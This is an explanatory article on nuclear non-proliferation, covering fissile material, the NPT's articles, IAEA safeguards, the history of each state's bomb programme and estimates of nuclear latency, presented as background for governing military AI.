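# Nuclear non-proliferation as a model for governing military AI: how the bomb spread, why it stopped at nine states, and what carries over

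## What does it take to build a nuclear weapon, and what do the non-proliferation rules forbid?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, and non-proliferation is the general name for the treaties, inspections, trade controls and political pressure with which governments try to stop it. The United States built the first atomic bombs and dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945. More than eighty years later nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, by the estimate in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which counts the world's weapons every year.)

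Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than almost anyone expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade as the bomb but, unlike it, have spread around the world.

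That is why people who want rules for military AI so often bring up nuclear history. Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, from software that sifts intelligence or helps a headquarters plan an operation to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The bomb is the best-known counterexample to the common assumption that every army will inevitably get such a useful technology. Some people have even proposed an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate. How well the comparison works depends on why only nine states have the bomb, and part of the reason is that it is hard to make.

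### Why the material is the hard part

A state that wants a usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a device that makes the material explode, and a means of delivery, such as an aircraft or missile. The fissile material must be highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium exists in nature in useful amounts, and both are difficult to produce. But Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, judges that most states that had the material could make at least a crude explosive from it (Bunn (2015), in a review of the book *Unmaking the Bomb*). A warhead small and sturdy enough to ride on a missile takes a good deal more engineering, so the device and the delivery system are real obstacles to a serious arsenal but much weaker obstacles to a first bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) also ranks the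 lack of usable material as the main constraint.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in weight. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. Enrichment means raising that share, which is expensive and technically demanding because the isotopes behave almost identically. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapon programmes typically aim for at least 90 percent.

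Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in reactors as they burn uranium, and it makes up about 1 percent of the spent fuel by weight. Extracting it chemically is called reprocessing. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of the same element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that reprocessing requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

Non-proliferation is difficult mostly because enrichment and reprocessing also have civilian uses. Operators can reconfigure a plant that enriches uranium for power stations to enrich it for weapons. Plutonium recovered for new reactor fuel could also go into a bomb. Weapons material can also be turned into reactor fuel. For twenty years the United States bought fuel made by diluting 500 tons of Russian highly enriched uranium, enough for more than 20,000 weapons. Bunn writes that until 2013, material from dismantled Russian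 bombs powered nearly one in ten American light bulbs.

A country that has power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant is much further from a weapon. It can buy its fuel abroad, and ordinary reactor fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A country that has either kind of plant but no bomb is in a more ambiguous position, called nuclear latency.

At the start of 2025, the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). A significant fraction of this is already in weapons or available for them. Fissile material is scarce only for those who have none and would have to make, buy or steal it.

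### What the treaty asks of each side

The central set of rules is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in July 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both come to support it, and entered into force in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

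Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. India, which first tested in 1974, would have to disarm to join. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its weapons, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021).

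Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The article does not forbid the five to help one another make weapons.

In Article II, the non-nuclear states make a matching promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The article bans making a weapon, but it doesn't stop a state from owning the plants and knowledge to make one later.

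Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The article also forbids any party to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with fissile material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

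Article IV, by contrast, recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, within the limits of Articles I and II. It also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. The article never mentions enrichment or reprocessing, and in practice the right leaves states wide room to do both. Robichaud observes in Asterisk that a state can meet all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

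Article VI, the disarmament clause, commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or target numbers and provides for no inspection of the five.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state has to give its reasons to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and lawyers still argue over whether it left validly. Iran could be the next to leave. Its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in mid-November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine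 and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the head of the parliament's national security committee said that parliament would pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided on one, the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported.

### What inspectors can and cannot check

Safeguards are essentially bookkeeping. A government lists its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors check the list. According to the IAEA's overview of the system, they compare a plant's records with the government's reports, verify the stock, take environmental samples, and install tamper-proof seals and cameras. The material that came in, minus what went out, should match what is in the building. The unit of concern is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA (2015) defines as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot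 be ruled out.

The sums work only for declared material. The standard agreement legally covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not. But in practice it gives inspectors access only to the sites and activities that the government has told them about, according to *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, by the US Congress's researchers Kerr and Nikitin (2017).

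Iraq showed that this gap mattered. It was a party to the NPT and accepted annual inspections, but the inspections almost entirely missed its extensive secret weapons programme. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and inspection teams with special UN backing went in. Some of the hidden work had gone on at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of what followed.

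The agency then changed what it looks for. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, Iraq and North Korea had shown that safeguards worked well on declared material but were poorly equipped to find anything else. The agency could introduce some remedies under its existing authority, including environmental sampling and satellite imagery. Others needed new legal powers, and in May 1997 its board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol.

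A state that adopts the Protocol has to report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, as well as on related research that involves no nuclear material and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may ask to see any building on a nuclear site with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there on an inspection, but must give 24 hours' notice for most other visits. They can also take samples at places the state never declared. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, describes this as a shift from accounting for known quantities to assembling a full picture of a state's nuclear activities. A state that could once hide a plant as long as its declared accounts balanced must now also make sure that inspectors can't detect the plant from its mines, imports and research or from the dust they sample.

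But the Protocol is optional. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, 47 had no Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A state that adopts it does not immediately receive the best result available, the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that have the Protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

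For the states it has assessed under its newest method, the agency also estimates how long each possible route to weapon material would take, sorting the routes into two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. It gives the most scrutiny to short routes and to those that involve enrichment or reprocessing. The agency therefore recognizes that some states are closer to a bomb than others, even though all of them have the same legal status as non-nuclear states.

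No protocol lets inspectors enter a site by force. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA in a February 2026 letter that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted in IAEA 2026). By June 2026 the agency still could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared, and it could only report this to governments. Inspectors in Iraq had not known what they were missing, whereas in Iran they lost track of material that had been declared to them.

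### Unequal obligations

Specialists use "horizontal proliferation" for the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them, and "vertical proliferation" for the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. The NPT has strict rules against horizontal proliferation but very loose ones on vertical proliferation.

A non-nuclear-weapon state breaches the treaty if it builds a single bomb, but one of the five nuclear-weapon states could build another thousand and at worst be guilty of negotiating in bad faith, which is hard to prove. The five also have no duty to accept safeguards, though the Arms Control Association notes that all of them have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspectors at particular civilian facilities. The other parties cannot outvote the five to change these terms, because Article VIII requires all five to approve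 any amendment.

When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons. The world total has fallen a long way since, mainly because Russia and the United States have been dismantling retired warheads, but the stock available for use is growing again. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that it was about 130 warheads larger in January 2026 than a year earlier. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal fastest. New START, the treaty that had capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The next month, France's president ordered an increase in the French arsenal.

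SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, sees this as a threat to the "grand bargain" in which other states forgo the bomb while the five move towards disarmament. The NPT's review conference of May 2026 ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. This supports Haggag's point less than it seems to, because the drafters had already removed much of the stronger language on disarmament and, according to the United Nations, a dispute over a paragraph about Iran finally blocked the text.

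The longer record also suggests that states have not made their membership strictly conditional on disarmament under Article VI. Membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975 and kept growing while the superpowers held tens of thousands of warheads, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. Resentment over the slow pace of disarmament may instead make states less willing to accept stricter inspections. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access, needs each state's consent, and several governments have opposed making it part of the standard that every non-nuclear-weapon state must meet.

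## Which states built nuclear weapons after 1945, when, and with whose help?

According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), ten states have built nuclear weapons: the nine that have them now and South Africa, which dismantled the half-dozen it had made. The table lists them by when they first tested or assembled an explosive device. The starting dates are approximate, because governments often drifted from research into weapons work before anyone signed an order.

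| State | Programme began | First device | Main outside help | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1941 | Test, July 1945 | Britain and Canada | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1943 | Test, August 1949 | Spying on the American project | 4,400 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | Test, October 1952 | Its own part in the American project | 225 |
| France | 1954 | Test, February 1960 | Little | 290 |
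| China | 1955 | Test, October 1964 | Soviet Union, until 1960 | 620 |
| Israel | Mid-1950s | Untested, about 1967 | France | 90 |
| India | 1964 | Test, May 1974 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | 190 |
| South Africa | About 1974 | Untested, 1979 | Some, extent disputed | 0 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Untested, mid-1980s (tests in May 1998) | Designs taken from Europe; China | 170 |
| North Korea | About 1980 | Test, October 2006 | Soviet training; Pakistani enrichment technology | 60 |

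### The American project and its first successors

The historian Alex Wellerstein writes that the American programme grew out of fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and that it relied heavily on British and Canadian support at the start. British scientists had concluded by the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and President Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort that autumn. The programme had cost about $2 billion by October 1945, or roughly 0.8 percent of that year's American GDP.

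By the end of 1944 the Allies knew that the German nuclear programme amounted to very little, but they continued their own work. American officials were already worried about a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, and they tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium ore. This was one of the earliest attempts to stop proliferation by controlling materials. It failed, partly because uranium was much more common than they had thought.

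Stalin approved a small bomb project during the war and turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had just survived an invasion and did not want to face an American nuclear monopoly. Two physicists spying for Moscow at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb, so Moscow could check one account against the other. The device the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

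Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the bomb. It could hardly have saved much more time, because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium.

Britain had expected to keep working with the United States on nuclear weapons after the war, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that closed American nuclear secrets even to allies. In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. They wanted a deterrent against the Soviet Union that did not depend on the United States, and they thought a great power ought to have one. British scientists had learned much of what they needed while working on the wartime American project, and they tested a device off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The United States resumed its help in 1958, by which time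 Britain had a hydrogen bomb.

France got less help from the wartime project, although a few French scientists had worked on the Canadian part of it. Its government began secret weapons work at the end of 1954. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, and the United States made them withdraw. Many French leaders concluded that if the United States would not support them in Egypt, it might not defend them against a Soviet invasion either. France tested its first device, developed mostly through its own research, in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

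### What Moscow gave China and Paris gave Israel

In January 1955, China decided to build a bomb, during a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait and less than two years after the Korean War ended. American leaders had hinted at using nuclear weapons in Korea and did so again over Taiwan. Mao Zedong wanted a bomb so that China would not have to give way to such threats.

The Soviet Union helped its ally China because it wanted Chinese uranium and because its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Mao's political support. Soviet experts trained Chinese scientists, supplied a research reactor and helped to design and equip an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. In October 1957 Moscow also promised a sample atomic bomb and technical data for making more.

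In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not deliver the sample bomb. Khrushchev was alarmed by how lightly Mao talked about nuclear war, and by China's shelling of Taiwanese-held islands in 1958. He was also negotiating a nuclear test ban with Washington, and giving China a bomb at the same time would have been awkward. Moscow withdrew its advisers in 1960. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

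China finished the Lanzhou plant without the Soviet advisers and tested a uranium device in October 1964. It is hard to say how much longer China would have needed without any Soviet help, but that help went into producing fissile material, the most difficult part of building a bomb. When Khrushchev withdrew the help, the plant was already too far along for that to stop it.

France helped Israel in a similar way. Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, feared that a small country surrounded by hostile neighbours could not rely on winning every conventional war. France and Israel shared an enemy in Egypt, which was supporting the rebels in French Algeria and which they had just fought together at Suez. In 1957 the French government agreed to supply a large reactor. French companies built it near Dimona in the Negev desert, along with an underground reprocessing plant. Norway supplied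 heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium.

Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, tried to end the arrangement. The two governments reached a compromise in 1960 under which French companies would complete their contracts and Israel would finish the remaining work and declare the reactor peaceful. France later stopped selling Israel uranium as well, but by then Israel had the reactor.

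Secrecy hid the Israeli programme from the United States at first. The political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that American intelligence did not learn of it until a few years after it began, and tended to underestimate its progress throughout the 1960s. Israel probably assembled its first crude devices just before the war of June 1967. The United States eventually accepted the weapons as long as Israel did not publicly acknowledge them.

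### The later builders

India had a capable nuclear establishment long before it had a weapons programme. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who had trained in England, led its atomic energy commission from 1948. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied the heavy water, both on the understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes. India also built a reprocessing plant.

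China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. Late in 1964 India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, allowed work on nuclear explosives to begin. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the reactor Canada had supplied. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The countries that sold nuclear technology responded by tightening their export rules.

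South Africa also began by researching supposedly peaceful nuclear explosives, in the early 1970s. It gained a military motive as Cuban troops arrived in Angola and the apartheid government grew more isolated. South Africa enriched its own uranium, and historians disagree on how much Israel and other countries helped. In 1977 it prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert, but a Soviet satellite spotted the work and foreign governments pressed South Africa to stop. It finished its first device in 1979 and never openly tested one.

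Pakistan began its programme in January 1972, a month after losing East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in a war with India. India's 1974 nuclear test made the programme more urgent. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company, came home in 1975 with designs for the company's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. Pakistan then bought parts from suppliers across Europe. Khan's network later sold the technology to others.

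Khan said China also provided a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, though China denies helping. Pakistan could probably have built a device by the mid-1980s. The United States mostly ignored the program at the time because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan conducted nuclear tests in May 1998, about two weeks after India's second round of tests.

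North Korea took the longest to build a bomb. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists from the 1950s and supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea then began building a larger reactor in about 1980. Miller writes that American intelligence noticed the construction in 1982, but realised only in 1984 that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium, and became convinced in 1989 that North Korea wanted a bomb. By 1992 the IAEA's analysis indicated that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

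The North Korean government feared the United States and South Korea, and it lost a patron when the Soviet Union collapsed. A 1994 deal with Washington froze its plutonium production until 2002, when the deal broke down. The government also acquired enrichment technology from Khan in the 1990s. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

Civil nuclear power played a small part in the spread of nuclear weapons. The first power station to supply a grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954, and seven of the ten states that built nuclear weapons started their weapons programmes in or after that year. Of those seven, only India and Pakistan had begun building a power reactor before they began pursuing the bomb, according to the dataset Miller uses. China and Israel had no power reactor even while they pursued it. The builders relied instead on military plants and on reactors nominally meant for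 research.

Later nuclear programs generally took longer than the early ones, even though the physics had long been public. The first four builders took roughly four to six years from the decision to build a bomb to the first device. China, Israel and India took nine or ten, Pakistan more than ten and North Korea about 26. Only South Africa, at about five years, matched the early pace. The later builders were generally poorer and had to work in secret, and some faced foreign efforts to stop them, but the dates alone are not enough to tell how much each factor slowed them.

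### Why lists of nuclear states give different dates

Any list of nuclear states involves some choices, because a test, a usable weapon and a public declaration are different events. They came close together in most of the early cases. The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after its first test, and Britain, France and China each announced their first test immediately. Israel and India are harder to date.

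Israel has never declared or openly tested a nuclear weapon, so the dates given for when it became a nuclear state range from 1960 to 1979. Counting from its first assembled devices gives about 1967. Some writers choose 1960, arguing that French and Israeli scientists worked together so closely that France's test that year created two nuclear states. Others choose 22 September 1979, when an American satellite detected a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, far out in the southern ocean. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear test. But the historian Avner Cohen, quoted in Wikiversity's openly edited online essay *Forecasting nuclear proliferation*, now sees a consensus that it was a nuclear test and that it was Israeli.

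There are three reasonable dates for India's bomb: 1974, about 1990 and 1998. India tested a device publicly in 1974, but it was a bulky experiment and India did not follow it with an arsenal. Its leaders hesitated through most of the 1980s. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi appears to have ordered deliverable weapons only towards the end of that decade, when Pakistan was close to having its own. India tested again and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state in May 1998.

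Many researchers count a state as possessing nuclear weapons only if it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver. *Country position on nuclear weapons* (Our World in Data, 2024) uses this definition, under which Israel qualifies without a test and India did not qualify by testing in 1974. The standard is sensible for anyone interested in military power, but it is hard to apply because outsiders, who can see a test, usually have to infer a deliverable weapon from intelligence, memoirs and leaks.

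The pattern depends on how each state's entry is dated. If it is dated by the first device, as in the table, two states joined in the 1940s, one in the 1950s, three in the 1960s, two in the 1970s, one in the 1980s, none in the 1990s, one in the 2000s and none since. That makes nine new nuclear states in the first 45 years and one in the 37 years since. Even in the 1960s, the busiest decade, the pace was far below what Kennedy's warning implied. By the end of the 1970s, eight states had built a device, about half the low end of his range.

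The slowdown looks much weaker if states are dated by their first test, because Pakistan moves from the 1980s to 1998. The Wikiversity essay uses this method and dates Israel to 1979. It finds that the gaps between new nuclear states have tended to lengthen, but argues that proliferation is still "alive and well" and reports no sign that the NPT slowed it. Eight intervals are too few to show much about whether the NPT had an effect. It is safer to conclude that new nuclear states have become rare, since none has emerged in the twenty years since North Korea's first test.

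The number of nuclear-armed states has barely changed in four decades. Nine states had tested or assembled a device by the mid-1980s. South Africa's disarmament brought the number down to eight, and North Korea brought it back to nine.

### The weapons that the Soviet Union left behind

The number of nuclear-armed states might have risen by three in December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as in Russia. Ukraine had roughly 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 and Belarus fewer than a hundred. There were also thousands of smaller battlefield weapons, which the Russian military had moved to Russia by May 1992.

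That month the three new states signed a protocol in Lisbon that committed them to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. Kazakhstan and Belarus carried this out with little dispute. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Belarus in 1996.

Ukraine bargained for longer. Some of its politicians wanted to keep the weapons as protection against Russia, and others wanted compensation for them. Under a deal with Russia and the United States in January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations. That December, in Budapest, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine written assurances that they would respect its borders and not use force against it. None of the three promised to defend Ukraine, so the assurances fell short of a security guarantee. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia broke its assurances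 when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

Ukraine could not have launched the nuclear weapons it gave up, which are often described as the world's third-largest arsenal. It did have the third-largest number of warheads on its soil, but Moscow kept the codes and the command system. An agreement of December 1991 required the Russian president to get Ukraine's consent before using the weapons, but Ukraine had no sure technical means of enforcing it.

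Ukraine did control the weapons in other ways. In 1992 it put the missile troops on its territory under its own defence ministry and claimed ownership of the warheads. It also had engineers and factories that had built Soviet missiles, so it might well have got around the locks with enough time. But many of the missiles had been designed to reach the United States and were poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. Ukraine had no plant to make fissile material and no industry to maintain or replace warheads as they aged. To keep a working arsenal, it would have had to build much of a weapons programme while Russia and the United States tried to prevent it.

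In 1991, Ukraine had physical possession of Soviet nuclear weapons and some bargaining power, but no usable deterrent. Our World in Data leaves Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan off its list of nuclear powers because they never had operational control of the weapons. Some other lists include them as former possessors. Belarus now says it hosts Russian nuclear weapons again, but hosting them does not make it a nuclear-armed state.

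### The arsenals today

The warheads in the table add up to about 9,745, the world total of usable weapons given in both Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI chapter and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists. That total excludes retired American and Russian warheads. Russia and the United States together have about 83 percent of these weapons. China may pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it would still have only about a quarter as many as either country.

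All these numbers are estimates, based on the missiles, aircraft and submarines that analysts can see and on how much fissile material a state has probably produced. The SIPRI chapter puts the number of warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases at 4,012, while the Federation's count, by the same two lead analysts, is 3,912. The uncertainty is greater for small, secretive programmes. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has "possibly" assembled around 60 warheads and has the material for at least 30 more.

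### How many states tried and stopped

Most states that have considered building a nuclear bomb have not built one. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) reviewed the history country by country and found that 31 states had at least explored the idea since the late 1930s, and that ten of them had acquired deliverable weapons.

The number in between is less certain. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, says in its summary that 17 states launched a weapons programme. The summary from its co-publisher, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says 16. So does Gudbergsdottir (2017), in a news story from the institute where Bleek teaches. Fortunately the difference hardly changes the result:

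| Stage | If 17 launched a programme | If 16 launched a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Explored, but never launched a programme | 14 of 31 (45%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Launched a programme, but never got a weapon | 7 of 17 (41%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Explored, and eventually got a weapon | 10 of 31 (32%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |

In the version of these data that Our World in Data uses, a state was "exploring" nuclear weapons if its leaders looked into whether a bomb was possible and desirable, or improved their ability to make one without setting up a dedicated programme. A state was "pursuing" them if it had an active programme to get nuclear weapons or to become able to build them at short notice.

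Other researchers use different criteria. Miller uses a dataset by the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a state as pursuing the bomb if it took an important step towards one, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. By that standard, 17 states pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, among them Australia, Egypt and Argentina. Adding the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had started earlier, brings the total to 20, half of which got the bomb. Several of these cases are judgement calls; Miller notes that scholars still debate whether Argentina ever meant to build a weapon.

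The true share of states that lost interest early is probably higher than any of these counts suggest. A government can discuss a bomb at a few secret meetings and drop the idea with almost no trace, whereas a finished arsenal is very hard to hide for decades. Among the states that launched a programme but got no weapon, Iraq lost its programme after a war, while others stopped under pressure or by choice. Some of these states may have got most of what they wanted without making a weapon, because a programme can count as pursuit even if it aims only at being able to build a bomb quickly.

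## What is nuclear latency, and how many states have had it?

A state has nuclear latency, and is called a latent nuclear power, if it could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so. Japan, the usual example, has reactors, experienced engineers, an enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium, but no bomb. Scholars disagree about how quickly a state must be able to build one to qualify, so their counts of latent nuclear powers range from five to about seventy.

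### Where scholars draw the line

The loosest definition of nuclear latency includes any state with a nuclear industry. A country that runs reactors has trained nuclear engineers, and many such countries could learn to make fissile material with enough time and money. But that might take ten or twenty years, which stretches the meaning of latency considerably.

Many researchers now prefer a stricter definition, under which a state is latent only if it has a plant that can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Such a state has overcome the main obstacle to building a bomb. The Singapore international studies school RSIS (2026) similarly counts a country as latent once it has the expertise and infrastructure for enrichment.

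Journalists and officials often use an even narrower category, the "threshold state", which could have a bomb, or at least the material for one, within weeks or months. There is no agreed list of threshold states, though almost anyone's list would have included Iran in early 2025.

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compared their count with earlier ones, including estimates by the physicist Frank Barnaby, the political scientist Stephen Meyer, the researchers Nelson and Sprecher, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA from 1997 to 2009.

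| What makes a state latent | Number of states | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| Any civil nuclear programme | Up to 69 | Barnaby, 2004 |
| Being "nuclear weapons capable" | 40 | ElBaradei, 2004 |
| Enough of ten industrial and technical resources | 34 | Meyer, 1984 |
| An enrichment or reprocessing plant of any size | 31 | Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015 |
| Large plants for making nuclear fuel, and no nuclear weapons | 5 | Nelson and Sprecher, 2010 |

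The rows are not strictly comparable. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted every state that qualified at any time from 1939 to 2012, including the ten that went on to build weapons. Nelson and Sprecher counted states that qualified at a single point in time, excluding those with nuclear weapons. Their five were Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Counting the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach began with the 69 countries that had ever operated a research reactor, assuming that a country without one was very unlikely to have built anything more advanced. They then searched trade journals, IAEA lists and other public records for enrichment and reprocessing plants. They accepted a plant only if two independent sources confirmed it, and they ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued one of these plants. They ruled out 38 countries, which left 31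 countries with 241 plants.

The totals have since grown a little. Fuhrmann's published *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants, and his *Influence Without Arms* (2024) puts the total at about 250 sites in 33 countries. If ten of those countries built weapons, the other 23 had the means to make fissile material but never built a bomb.

Bleek also found that 31 states had explored nuclear weapons, but the matching number is a coincidence and the two lists differ. For example, the Netherlands enriches uranium but has never shown serious interest in a bomb, while Switzerland studied the idea of a bomb for years without building an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

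Many of the ten latent states that went nuclear had decided on a bomb first and built the plants to get it. The American wartime plants existed only to make bombs, and so did the underground plant at Dimona. These states were latent only for the short time between having the material and having the weapon. "Ten out of 31" therefore doesn't mean that a latent state has about a one in three chance of going nuclear.

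Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 22 of the 31 states built at least one plant with a military purpose. All ten nuclear-armed states must be among those 22, so 12 states had military plants but no bomb. The other nine had only civil plants, and none of them built a bomb, though this is partly true by definition, since a plant that makes material for weapons counts as military. Still, the one-in-three figure clearly mixes states that wanted a bomb with states that wanted reactor fuel.

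Latency also stopped spreading in the early 1970s, and the number of countries with a working plant has been fairly steady since. In 1987, the busiest year, 22 countries ran 99 plants between them. The total of 31 countries is higher because some closed their plants before others opened theirs.

The dataset has some weaknesses, most of which its makers point out. Laboratory-scale plants make up about 40 percent of the total, and some of those could have produced only tiny amounts of plutonium. Yugoslavia had nothing larger, yet it counts as latent alongside Japan. The drawback of excluding such states is that even a small plant can matter, depending on who has it. In the late 1970s, American officials worried that a laboratory-scale reprocessing plant Italy was selling to Iraq would let Saddam Hussein make nuclear weapons.

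The dataset also includes any plant on which construction started, even if it was never finished, although most builders finished theirs. About two-thirds of the 31 states built at least one plant in secret, so the dataset may be missing a few that no outsider has found.

### Counting factories and skills

Before this dataset existed, political scientists usually measured latency by looking at a country's industry in general. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, scored 192 countries from 1939 to 2002 by this method. A country gets one point for each of the following:

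- known uranium deposits or past uranium production
- steel or aluminium production
- nitric or sulphuric acid production
- nitrogen fertiliser production
- production of both motor vehicles and radios or televisions
- at least three years' experience of running a nuclear reactor
- enough electricity generation to run a weapons programme, which they set at about 200 megawatts

The score therefore runs from zero to seven. Most of the items are proxies for skills that are hard to observe directly. For instance, car and television factories indicate that a country has people who understand electronics.

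Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that the index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score in 2001. All four had run research reactors, but none had a nuclear power station or a way to make fissile material. Jo and Gartzke had dropped some of Meyer's older indicators, such as cement production, because almost every country met them. By 2001 much the same was true of steel and fertiliser production.

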